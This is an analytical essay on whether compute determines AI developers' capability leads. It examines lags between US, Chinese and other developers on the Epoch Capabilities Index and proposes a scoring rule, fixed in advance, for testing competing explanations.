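Rivals with nearly equal compute should be close whether or not compute matters, so developers with very different amounts are a better test. The most useful cases are the Chinese developers, with about a tenth of the leaders' compute, and xAI, Meta and Anthropic, whose results have not always matched their compute. Unless another edition is named, the index scores below come from Epoch AI's edition of 1 September 2026, so some differ by a point or more from those given earlier.

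### Chinese developers and open-weight developers

Chinese developers are consistently short of compute, but developers of open-weight models as a group are not. The two groups are often confused, although OpenAI and Google have both released open-weight models and Alibaba kept the weights of its Qwen3-Max private. Until the end of 2024, several of the best open models came from Meta, which had plenty of chips. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that Meta's Llama 3 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming. A shortage of compute probably doesn't explain that delay.

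By 2026 the strongest open-weight models were mostly Chinese, so estimates of how far open-weight models trail and how far Chinese models trail now cover many of the same developers. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, since January. It also found that Chinese models, open or closed, had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Every model that led the index in that period was American.

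Government testers have found similar lags. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks and some longer simulated attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in spring 2026.

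These estimates differ partly because analysts can count the months in several ways. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a follower's score rarely equals any leader's score exactly. An analyst can count from the leading model that scored just above the follower, from the one just below, or from a fitted trend line. For GLM-5.2, these methods give lags of 6.9, 8.3 and 8.7 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) uses Artificial Analysis's index and matches GLM-5.2 to a model that OpenAI had released only 3.4 months earlier.

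Epoch AI's own figures of four months and 8 points also look inconsistent, since the frontier takes about seven months to rise 8 points. This is probably because Epoch counts the four months from the date a closed model first reached a given score, but measures the 8 points against the best closed model available at the time.

### How much efficiency the followers recovered

If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the lag formula predicts that a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute will be 11 months behind. A developer that is only L months behind must be getting more out of each chip than its rival, by a factor of

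recovered efficiency = 10 / 12^(L/12)

If the followers lag by four months, they have made up for a compute shortage by a factor of 10 / 2.3, or about 4.4. If they lag by seven months, the factor is 10 / 4.3, or about 2.3. They remain short by a factor of 2.3 to 4.3. If software improves sixfold a year instead of threefold, the factor they have made up falls to between 1.6 and 3.5.

The table applies the formula to the best model from each of five Chinese developers up to August 2026. Each model's lag starts from the first American model to reach the same score.

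| Developer | Model and release date | ECI | Lag in months | Recovered efficiency, if compute was a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, 16 July | 157.3 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max, 2 August | 156.4 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro 0813, 13 August | 155.2 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-5.2, 16 June | 152.0 | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3, 1 June | 147.8 | 9.8 | 1.3 |

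Anthropic accused MiniMax of more distillation than any other company, so it is surprising that MiniMax's lag is nearly what the formula predicts for a developer that has recovered nothing. But MiniMax may have had much less than a tenth of the leaders' compute, because Epoch AI's tenfold gap is between Anthropic and the combined total for MiniMax and Zhipu AI. If MiniMax had a twentieth of the leaders' compute, its recovered efficiency would be 2.6.

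The assumption of a tenth could be too low for Alibaba, a large technology company. With a third of the leaders' compute, Alibaba would be expected to lag by 5.3 months without any extra efficiency, slightly more than it did. Chinese developers can also rent chips through the cloud or obtain smuggled ones, which makes their total compute hard to estimate.

Training runs provide a separate check. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, about an eleventh of its speculative figure for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, almost six months after GPT-5, and scored 1.8 points lower. If software progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of three each year, it would have cut it by a factor of only 1.7 in that time. After allowing for the lower score, Moonshot still used only about a fifth of the compute that progress shared by the whole field would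 predict. This fivefold difference is slightly larger than the highest figure in the table, though the estimate for GPT-5 could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

These developers trail, as they should if compute is decisive, but their lag is shorter than that view predicts. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that the lag has stayed steady because the compute gap has not changed much. The diffusion explanation can account for the extra efficiency that keeps the lag short. At the copying rate Gan assumed, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would settle about 6.5 months behind. That is within the observed range, though the match could be a coincidence.

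The explanation that compute is unimportant fits this case worst, because luck alone would not keep every Chinese developer behind for more than three years. Its defenders could reply that a tenth of the leaders' compute is below the minimum needed to keep up, or that Chinese companies trail because they pay their researchers less.

### Whether tests flatter the followers

Kimi K3's rank depends heavily on the test. In July 2026 it ranked above Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's front-end coding tests, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said it had "all but erased" the American lead. K3 may also beat Fable 5 on the set of four tests Cloutier and colleagues chose for AI agents, although their firm still prefers Fable 5 for daily work. But K3 was more than four months behind on the Epoch index, and The Decoder reports that AISI and CAISI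 found it far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser.

Tuning for benchmarks could produce this pattern. Cloutier and colleagues consider it easy for a developer to write practice tasks that closely resemble a public test and train its model on them by reinforcement learning. Followers may gain more from this than leaders, because the leaders have already shown which abilities are achievable. Second Thoughts suggests that Chinese developers focus on areas where American models have succeeded. When a leader develops an ability nobody has thought to test, its benchmark scores don't reflect that ability until someone writes a test for it.

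Second Thoughts therefore puts the true Chinese lag at about eight months, rather than the three to six months people usually quote. With an eight-month lag, recovered efficiency falls to 1.9. Each month that tuning removes from the measured lag makes the follower look 23 per cent more efficient than it is.

If tuning models for tests were the main reason for short lags, lags would probably be longer on tests that developers are less likely to have prepared for. The evidence for this is mixed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs and six to seven months on an index of hacking ability, compared with four months on its general index. But GLM-5.2 was only four months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks and almost seven behind on the general index.

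Delays between training and release are another reason to think the measured lags are too short. Cloutier and colleagues say that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, and they suggest a delay of about 114 days between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5. If a leader withholds its models for three months longer than a follower does, and the measured lag is four months, the true lag is seven.

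### xAI's large training runs

xAI's Grok 4 is the strongest case against compute, at least if compute means the size of the final training run. Epoch AI's speculative estimates are 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, a ratio of 7.6. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. It scored 146.9, only 0.6 points below OpenAI's o3-pro, the leader at the time. The uncertainty in both scores is larger than that difference, so xAI may have been level or even slightly ahead. Four weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150.

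If each doubling of training compute adds 2.8 to 3.9 points, Grok 4's extra compute should have put it 8 to 11 points ahead of GPT-5, but it was 3 points behind. If the compute estimates are right, OpenAI got 13 to 16 times as much from each operation. That difference is very large, but smaller than the 41-fold spread Mertens and colleagues found between efficient and inefficient models. Epoch AI also thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

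xAI looks much better when measured by total compute. At the end of 2024 it had about half as much as OpenAI, which should have left it nearly 4 points behind, but Grok 4 did better than that. xAI may have managed this by using an unusually large share of its chips for one training run, which would have left fewer for experiments that could have improved its next model.

xAI then fell further behind OpenAI. Grok 4.20 was 4.1 points behind OpenAI's best model in February 2026, and Grok 4.3 Beta was 9.4 points behind in April. Grok 4.6 narrowed the gap to 5.6 points in August. OpenAI had 2.8 times as much compute as xAI at the end of 2025, which predicts a gap of about 6 points.

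The main confounder is that staff left after the merger with SpaceX. Second Thoughts argues that SpaceXAI rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic because it could not make use of it. A company that expected to win by having the largest cluster would have wanted to keep those chips, but one without enough staff to use them or enough customers might sensibly rent some out even if compute is very valuable.

xAI's history therefore damages the cluster claim, since neither a huge cluster nor an exceptionally large training run gave it a lasting lead. It is compatible with the returns claim if total compute is what matters. Distilling OpenAI's models may also have helped xAI stay within months of the front.

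### Meta's failure and recovery

Meta owned more compute at the end of 2025 than OpenAI rented, although only about half of it went to Meta's AI laboratory. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, which FutureSearch called "a bust". Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.0, which was 9.6 points below OpenAI's o1 and no better than DeepSeek-V3, which a much poorer developer had released the previous December.

OpenAI had about 1.6 times as much compute as Meta's laboratory at the end of 2024, which should have given it a lead of less than 3 points. About half of the actual gap probably came from Meta's failure to adopt reasoning methods, since GPT-4.5, which also lacked them, led Llama 4 Maverick by only 4.6 points. The rest could be due to management. Second Thoughts describes Meta's AI efforts as suffering from dysfunction and leadership changes.

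In April 2026, after a year of hiring and heavy spending, Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 152.6, 6 points below OpenAI's best model. On the June edition of the index, Meta seemed to have recovered further, to within 3.3 points. But Muse Spark 1.2 was 6.6 points behind in August, so by this measure Meta did not keep gaining over the summer. Its recovery also looks smaller when measured in months than in points. Llama 4 Maverick came out 6.8 months after another developer first reached its score, compared with 4.6 months for Muse Spark and about 6 months for Muse Spark 1.2.

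OpenAI's compute advantage over Meta rose from 1.6 to 1.8 times during 2025, yet Meta's gap shrank from 9.6 points to 6. Meta may have needed more compute to build Muse Spark, but its compute relative to OpenAI's fell, so that ratio cannot explain why Meta gained ground. New staff and methods are a better explanation. Many of the staff came from rivals, which also fits the diffusion explanation.

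The estimates for Meta's laboratory are rough, however. Epoch AI notes that Meta began to give frontier AI much higher priority in late 2025 and signed large cloud contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. By the time it trained Muse Spark, its laboratory may have had more compute relative to OpenAI than the December figures suggest.

Llama 4 is good evidence for the irrelevance explanation, because poor methods cost Meta several times more points than its shortage of compute did.

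### Anthropic's results with less compute

Anthropic had about two thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, yet many people thought it had the better models. FutureSearch ranked it first in model quality in early 2026. According to Second Thoughts, insiders were in near agreement that winter that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered, especially programming.

The index gives a less flattering picture. From February 2025 to June 2026 Anthropic released nine models that beat its own previous best score. On average they were about 2 points below OpenAI's best model at the time. The results for 2026 were:

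| Anthropic model | Release date in 2026 | ECI | OpenAI's best at the time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 155.0 | 156.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 155.9 | 158.6 | −2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 157.7 | 161.7 | −4.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 161.7 | +0.8 |

Anthropic kept its lead on the index for the rest of the summer, according to data from 1 September. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored 1.4 points below Fable 5.

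The returns claim predicts that Anthropic will be 2 to 3 points behind on average and occasionally ahead. That is what happened, but gaps this small are also consistent with the irrelevance explanation. If we compare research compute instead, OpenAI had only 1.1 to 1.2 times as much as Anthropic, so the expected gap is at most about one point.

Anthropic's products may have made its models look better than they were. Cloutier and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.5 on their tests, but Opus gave users a better experience. They attribute the better experience to Anthropic's work on the harness, the software that lets a model carry out long tasks with tools. Anthropic also had fewer projects than OpenAI, which pursued video, advertising, wearable devices and shopping agents. Anthropic may therefore have put as much compute as OpenAI into the abilities programmers cared about most.

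### Weighing the cases together

The next table compares each developer with OpenAI, using 3.9 points per doubling to predict the gap. The compute ratios are from the end of the previous year, except for Anthropic, whose row covers both years.

| Developer and date | OpenAI's compute divided by the developer's | Predicted gap in points | Observed gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025–26 | 1.5–1.8 | 2–3 | 2 on average |
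| Meta, April 2025 | 1.6 | 3 | 9.6 |
| Meta, April 2026 | 1.8 | 3 | 6.0 |
| xAI, July 2025 | 1.9 | 4 | 0.6 |
| SpaceXAI, August 2026 | 2.8 | 6 | 5.6 |
| Five Chinese developers, summer 2026 | about 10 | 13 | 8 on average (4 to 14) |

The Chinese developers' results support the entry claim, since nobody with a tenth of the leaders' compute has taken first place. They also show that a tenth can be enough to stay within half a year of the leaders. There is more evidence against the cluster claim, because xAI's giant cluster and Meta's large stock of chips did not give them a lasting lead, and OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic did not grow.

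The returns claim holds up better than the best-known anecdotes suggest. A straight line through zero, fitted to the six rows, gives about 3.1 points per doubling of compute, close to the 2.8 points from Meta's Llama models. But the estimate falls to 2.5 without the two Meta rows and rises to 4.6 without the Chinese row. Distillation may also have narrowed the Chinese gap, in which case a doubling is worth more than 3.1 points.

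OpenAI led for most of the period and also had the most compute. This is a single piece of evidence that compute decides who leads. The other developers all had less compute and were usually behind, but they don't each add further evidence, because OpenAI is the reference point for having led, and everyone is behind the leader by definition. If compute didn't matter, the leader among five American developers would still have the most compute one time in five by chance, or two in five if Google counts as OpenAI's equal in compute.

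Hindsight also affects which cases people discuss. Grok 4 and Llama 4 became famous because their results surprised people, while few people discuss developers who fell behind as expected. In April 2026 the French company Mistral, which Epoch AI describes as relatively short of compute, released a model with a score that OpenAI had reached 16 months earlier. Counting this case would make compute look more important. Nvidia is discussed just as little, although it designs the chips other developers want and its Nemotron 3 Ultra was still 14 months behind in June. That case would make compute look less important, but Nvidia may have given the project few of its chips.

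Hindsight is an even greater problem when choosing how to measure compute, because anyone who already knows the results can pick the measure that makes compute look decisive or irrelevant. xAI used far more compute than OpenAI in the final training run but had half as much in its whole fleet. Meta owned more chips than OpenAI, but its laboratory used fewer than OpenAI did.

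## Future observations that would tell the explanations apart

Writing predictions down in advance avoids hindsight bias. The table lists seven events that could happen in the next few years and what each explanation predicts about them.

| Event | Parity (compute decides) | Irrelevance | Diffusion | Data needed | What could spoil the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leader has at least three times another's compute for a year | The follower drops about five months behind | No lasting gap in either direction | The follower drops about four months behind, then holds steady | Chips each developer uses, release dates, index scores | The extra chips serve customers; the leader withholds its best model |
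| A leader suddenly loses compute (delay, cancelled rental, training pause) | Its next models lag in proportion to the loss | Little change after a short disruption | A smaller lag, which copying limits | Size and date of the loss, and which work the company cut | The loss is small, or the company replaces the chips |
| A developer with a third of the leader's compute leads a broad index for six months | Very unlikely | Quite likely | Unlikely, since copying alone doesn't put a follower ahead | Compute for research as well as in total | With many small developers, one may get lucky |
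| Copying stops because companies withhold models or staff stop moving | Gaps settle at the size that compute predicts | Gaps follow skill, not compute | Gaps widen, most of all for those who copied most | Staff moves, blocked accounts, dates of internal models | Followers learn from open-weight models instead |
| The US–Chinese compute ratio doubles, from 10 to 20 | The Chinese lag grows by about three months | No change | The lag grows by about one month | Chinese developers' chips, including those abroad | Smuggling, foreign rentals, a change in distillation |
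| A compute-rich follower adds compute but keeps its methods | It closes much of its gap | It stays where it was | It moves closer | Chips its own laboratory uses, and its hiring | It rents the chips out, or hires new staff as well |
| AI systems do most AI research | Leads grow, and the developer with the most chips gains most | Speed-ups don't follow compute | Everyone speeds up, and lags in months barely change | Compute that runs AI researchers | Companies keep the best systems internal |

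### How far the leaders' plans diverge

OpenAI had about 1.5 times Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 and has told investors that its advantage will widen. But the two companies' planned compute differs by much less than a factor of three.

| Date and measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026, outside forecasts | 5–6 GW | 5–6 GW | 0.8–1.2 |
| End of 2027 | about 12 GW | 7–8 GW | 1.5–1.7 |
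| 2030, planned or signed | 30 GW | 16–17 GW | 1.8–1.9 |
| Spending to the end of 2030, forecast or committed | $750–856 billion | $452 billion | 1.7–1.9 |

Epoch AI cites the forecasts for 2026 and uses 12 gigawatts to illustrate OpenAI's "low double-digit" target for 2027. The 2027 figure for Anthropic is OpenAI's estimate. For 2030, *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* (龙) reports that The Information counted 14.8 gigawatts that Anthropic had signed for between October 2025 and September 2026, in addition to the one or two it already had. *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足* (鲍 and 张) gives OpenAI's lower spending forecast, and *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) gives the higher one. Anthropic's $452 billion is the part of its commitments that falls before 2031, which *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*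 (EconoTimes, 2026) reports.

At a ratio of 1.9, the lag formula gives 3.1 months. So if both companies carry out their plans, OpenAI should lead by only about three months even if compute determines who is ahead. Observing a lead that small would do very little to distinguish the explanations.

The 2030 ratio could be higher, because some of Anthropic's capacity will arrive after 2030. Inter Capital, an investment firm, puts the arrival of 3.5 gigawatts of Google chips in 2027–2031. The ratio could also be lower, because Anthropic kept signing deals. The Information counted $517 billion in obligations, and the amended filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion, though the filing may include kinds of obligation that The Information left out.

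OpenAI's 30 gigawatts are no more certain. Most of the 6 gigawatts it has contracted from Oracle are still in development. Adding up its announcements may also count the same capacity twice. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports a deal for buildings, and Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations* mentions a commitment to Nvidia of 12 gigawatts by 2030. The Nvidia chips could go into the SB Energy buildings.

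A capacity of 30 gigawatts would be three times Anthropic's only if Anthropic lost or postponed roughly 40 per cent of what it has signed for and ended up with 10 gigawatts. It would be five times Anthropic's only if Anthropic stopped at 6 gigawatts, about what forecasters expected it to have at the end of 2026.

A disappointing year for AI sales could produce such a gap in compute. Amodei says Anthropic plans its capacity around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay its bills if demand falls short. OpenAI is taking more risk. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). If demand is weak, OpenAI might keep building while Anthropic holds back, or OpenAI might run out of money first.

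Shortages could also help tell the two explanations apart. Nvidia's chief executive has said that supply meets only about 70 per cent of demand. Local opposition to data centres is also growing. Voters favoured restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten American states, according to *OpenAI оплатит электричество своих дата-центров* (2026).

If the developers' compute diverged, how much we could learn from it would depend on the cause. The test would be clearest if Anthropic had less compute because it was cautious about demand or because a county refused a permit, since the shortage would then not be a result of the quality of its models.

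### What a ratio of three or five should produce

The next table again assumes that effective compute grows twelvefold a year. The diffusion column uses Gan's model, in which the follower closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month by copying. The thresholds are one third and two thirds of the lag the formula predicts.

| Compute ratio | Lag if compute decides and methods are shared | Lag in Gan's diffusion model | Counts against compute | Counts against irrelevance |
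|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 3.1 months | 2.6 months | below 1.0 | above 2.1 |
| 3 | 5.3 months | 4.0 months | below 1.8 | above 3.5 |
| 5 | 7.8 months | 5.2 months | below 2.6 | above 5.2 |

The lower thresholds are fairly lenient toward the view that compute matters. The Llama models gave the lowest estimate of the gain from doubling compute, 2.8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Even that estimate implies a lag of 3.8 months at a compute ratio of three, about twice the lag that would count against that view.

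The lag should begin to appear in public scores seven to ten months after the new chips start work. A large training run takes perhaps three months, and Cloutier and colleagues suggest that companies have waited about four to seven months between finishing a model and releasing it. A check after three months would mostly cover models from before the divergence.

The lag between two flagship models also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about five months under the smaller, 6.4-fold spread in efficiency used earlier. Averaging over four of the follower's releases cuts this to about two and a half months, if their errors are independent. At a ratio of three, the average lag then has a 76 per cent chance of exceeding 3.5 months if compute determines the lag, and an 8 per cent chance if compute is irrelevant. Someone who was 50 per cent confident that compute matters would be 91 per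 cent confident after seeing a lag that long. The equivalent figure is 98 per cent at a ratio of five, but only 77 per cent at 1.9.

These numbers are probably too optimistic, because successive models from one company share staff and data. If four releases provide no more information than one, the result at a ratio of three raises belief only from 50 to 73 per cent. Several pairs of developers would provide much better evidence than one pair.

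A long lag would count against the explanation that compute is unimportant, but it would not show whether methods also spread, since both lag columns reach the upper thresholds. A short lag would also be ambiguous, because at a ratio of three, Gan's model gives a lag below 1.8 months if the follower copies at more than twice the assumed rate. Ruling out such fast copying requires a separate test.

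### A scoring rule fixed in advance

The following rule would apply to any two of the five American developers. Someone would have to publish the rule and name the pairs before the results are known.

The compute measure is Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips a developer uses, in H100-equivalents, excluding chips it leases to others. The ratio must be at least three at the start, middle and end of a twelve-month period. Research compute would be a better measure, but most developers don't disclose it. Choosing the measure early is important because the alternatives give different results. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing power, the basis of H100-equivalents, grew only 2.6-fold. A developer with the newest chips could therefore appear to have much more compute on one measure than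 on the other.

The capability index is the ECI, with every score taken from the edition current on the last day of the test. Epoch AI fits the ECI to benchmark results alone, without assuming how capability relates to compute. An index that used compute as an input would make the test circular.

The rule also has to cover changes to the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the new statistical method that Epoch AI adopted in November 2026. The change shifted stronger models' scores by only about a point on average, but a later revision could shift them more. In Manifold's prediction-market question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, the person who resolves the question can adjust scores whose meaning has changed. Nobody should have that freedom in a test of this kind. If Epoch AI can't score both developers'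 models in the same edition of the index, the test is void.

The result is a lag in months rather than a gap in points. *General capability*, a forum essay, argues that no existing scale of AI capability has intervals of equal meaning, so a five-point gap may represent more progress at one level than at another. Measuring a lag only requires ranking the models. Each time the follower sets a new best score, the scorer counts the months since the leader first reached that score. The lag is negative if the leader reaches it later.

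The test scores releases from month 9 to month 21 after the compute ratio first reaches three, and the verdict depends on their average lag. If there are fewer than four qualifying releases, there is no verdict. For example, if OpenAI's compute reaches three times Meta's in January 2028 and stays above that level, scoring would begin in October 2028. If Meta then released four models with lags of 4, 6, 1 and −1 months, the average would be 2.5 months and the result would be inconclusive. An average of 1.5 months would count as evidence against the importance of compute.

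A second index should serve as a check, because developers can tune their models for particular benchmarks. Zvi's *AI #195* notes that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI but trailed it by three points on Artificial Analysis's index. If the two indexes support opposite explanations, the result should count as inconclusive.

### A long lead for a developer with little compute

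The irrelevance explanation would get its best support if a developer with a third of the leader's compute took first place and stayed there for six months. The developer would have to use its compute more than three times as efficiently as the leader. If compute determines the ranking, and the scatter is the same as above, the chance of this is 14 per cent in one comparison. The former leader would probably release at least one new flagship during the six months, which would require the developer to win a second comparison. If the two comparisons are independent, the chance of winning both is 2 per cent. If compute is irrelevant and the two developers are equally skilled, the chances are 50 per cent for one comparison and 25 per cent for both. Diffusion cannot easily explain such a lead either, since copying alone doesn't put a follower ahead.

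The main danger is that there are many developers with little compute, so one of them may succeed by chance. If ten of them each have an independent 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18 per cent, and journalists will write about that one. The rule should include a list of candidates made beforehand or an adjustment for their number.

A lead should also be large enough that it is unlikely to be measurement error. Epoch AI's new method estimates the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave GPT-6 Astra a 72 per cent chance of being better than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99 per cent chance of being better than Claude Fable 5.1. A sensible requirement is an average probability of at least 90 per cent over the six months, which the lead over Opus 5.5 would not meet.

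Comparing total compute could mislead, because developers use different shares of it for research. Suppose the leader uses half its chips for research, as OpenAI did in 2025, while a rival with a third as many chips has few customers and uses 90 per cent of its chips for research. The leader then has only 1.7 times the rival's research compute. A defender of the equal-compute explanation could fairly say that the rival was not very short of compute for research.

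### An end to copying

The diffusion explanation makes its clearest prediction about followers who depend on stronger models. According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that a sixteenfold American advantage in training compute would produce a lead of about 13 months without distillation, and that distillation removes about half of that lead. These figures are second-hand, but the first is close to the 13.4 months from the lag formula. If the estimate is right, cutting off distillation should roughly double the Chinese lag, from 6.5 months to 13.

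In Gan's model, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute moves at a quarter of the leader's speed when it can copy nothing. It would fall another nine months behind each year, so the extra six and a half months of lag would take about nine months to build up. If the lag stayed near six months for two years after copying stopped, distillation probably had not been keeping it short.

Among the leading American developers, whose compute is more equal, the diffusion explanation predicts longer leads rather than a fixed order. A company that made a lucky discovery would keep its advantage until others repeated the work. The median leading model stayed in front for about seven weeks between 2024 and 2026. If that time rose to several months after companies became more secretive, while the compute ratios stayed the same, it would mean copying had been keeping the leaders close.

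The restrictions of late 2026 don't provide this test. Anthropic limits Claude Mythos 5.2 to verified organisations, but TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) explains that Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Rivals can still train on the outputs of Fable 5.2. OpenAI similarly restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. These limits withhold dangerous skills more than general ability. A better test would require a company to withhold its best general model from release for at least six months, though even then followers could still learn from open-weight models.

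### Tests that would be harder to read

A large, sudden loss of compute could be a good test, because a cancelled contract or a delayed building has little to do with how good a company's models are, but the most likely losses are too small. If the SpaceX rental ended, Anthropic would lose perhaps 900,000 H100-equivalents out of the roughly 5 to 7 million that 5 to 6 gigawatts would supply. Losing that 13 to 18 per cent should set Anthropic back by less than a month, a delay too short to distinguish from chance.

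A larger loss could happen if cloud suppliers that also compete with Anthropic "prioritize their own compute needs", a risk Anthropic discloses in its filing, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Even then, companies may find replacements. In autumn 2026 the cloud company TensorWave lost a preliminary lease of up to 650 megawatts in Texas. Soon afterwards it agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts from several data centres, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*.

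We would learn even less from a pause in training. A company that trains nothing for three months will fall behind under every explanation. Only its recovery could help tell the explanations apart, but a company that kept running experiments during the pause might recover quickly for that reason alone.

SpaceXAI could become the compute-rich follower. SpaceX plans to add 10 gigawatts in 2027 to its existing 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*. That would match OpenAI's rough target for the end of that year. If SpaceX used all of this capacity for its own Grok models, and compute determines performance, the 5.6-point gap of August 2026 should almost disappear by late 2028. But SpaceX leases much of its capacity to Anthropic, Google and others, and Zvi, in *AI #196*, thinks it should probably give up on its own models and provide the compute to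 others. It is also unrealistic to assume that methods will stay the same, because a company that spends this much on chips will try to hire people who can use them.

The US–Chinese compute gap may not widen enough to tell the explanations apart. Heffernan cites estimates of $764 billion in AI-related capital spending by the large American companies in 2026 and $102 billion by the Chinese ones, but spending is growing at similar rates in both groups. Even if the compute ratio doubled from 10 to 20, the predicted change of three months would be small compared with the historical range of 4 to 14 months. Hidden chips are another source of error. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

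If AI systems come to do most AI research, the cluster claim can be tested, because a company could then turn chips directly into research labour. thezvi reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to reach this point, and as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. The gap between developers must again be measured in months. If the frontier's speed doubles from 14 to 28 points a year, a constant lag of three months grows from 3.5 points to 7, so the leader appears to pull away even though the lag hasn't changed. The result would support compute as the explanation only if the lag in months grows, and grows most for the developers with the fewest chips.

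### Observations that would not help

Continued closeness between OpenAI and Anthropic would be almost no help in telling the explanations apart while the two companies have similar compute. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 with an ECI score of 174, five points above the previous best. OpenAI matched that score eight days later with GPT-6.2 Astra. Forecasters expected the two companies to have about the same computing capacity by then, so all three explanations predict a close race.

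A record on one benchmark would not tell the explanations apart either, because with enough benchmarks every leading developer will hold a record on at least one. In Anthropic's own results, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench by 53.9 to 51.4 per cent, though Fable 5.2 was ahead on Artificial Analysis's composite index.

Revenue is a poor guide as well. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives Anthropic's annualised revenue as a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026 and OpenAI's as over $40 billion in August. This doesn't prove that the company with less compute won, because sales depend on products and prices as well as on models, and a company short of chips has to turn customers away. Anthropic's higher revenue also pays for more compute, so a later lead in capability would fit either explanation.

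Data center capacity that has only been announced should not count as compute until the chips are running. Faster progress at the frontier would help distinguish the explanations only if some developers sped up more than others. One failed flagship model would be weak evidence for either explanation, since flagship models sometimes fail.

### Missing data

The most important missing number is how much compute each developer uses for research and training. Anthropic's filing describes its compute as a single resource shared by all workloads, and Tom's Hardware found no power figures in it and no explanation of how the company divides its compute. Outsiders have to guess what share of Google's and Meta's chips goes to their AI laboratories. Developers could fill most of this gap without revealing their methods by reporting every six months the average power they use for research, for training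 and for serving customers.

According to Heffernan's *SpaceX*, the company's quarterly report already gives the power draw of its installed AI chips, which was 1.4 gigawatts in June 2026, up from 0.4 a year earlier. The figure would be more useful if SpaceX separated its own use from its tenants'. OpenAI has promised to publish the electricity consumption of its data centres, which would let outsiders check its claims about capacity.

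Public benchmarks also leave out base models, because they measure only finished products. In late November 2026 OpenAI published how the perplexity of its base models had improved over time and asked other developers to do the same. If they did, companies could compare how much pre-training compute had improved their models before any tuning for tests. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is the quantity that scaling laws predict. The companies would need to test on the same unpublished text and measure error per character, because each divides text into tokens differently. Even then, perplexity would miss most of what reinforcement learning adds.

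Testers also need to know when each model finished training, including models that a company never releases. Evaluators embedded in the companies could record those dates and publish them later. Zvi notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has agreed to some form of embedded evaluators.

To test diffusion, researchers would need regular counts of staff who move between developers, grouped by the kind of work they did. They would also need regular counts of the exchanges that each company blocks as suspected distillation. Chinese developers would have to disclose the chips they rent abroad, which they are unlikely to do while the United States restricts those chips.
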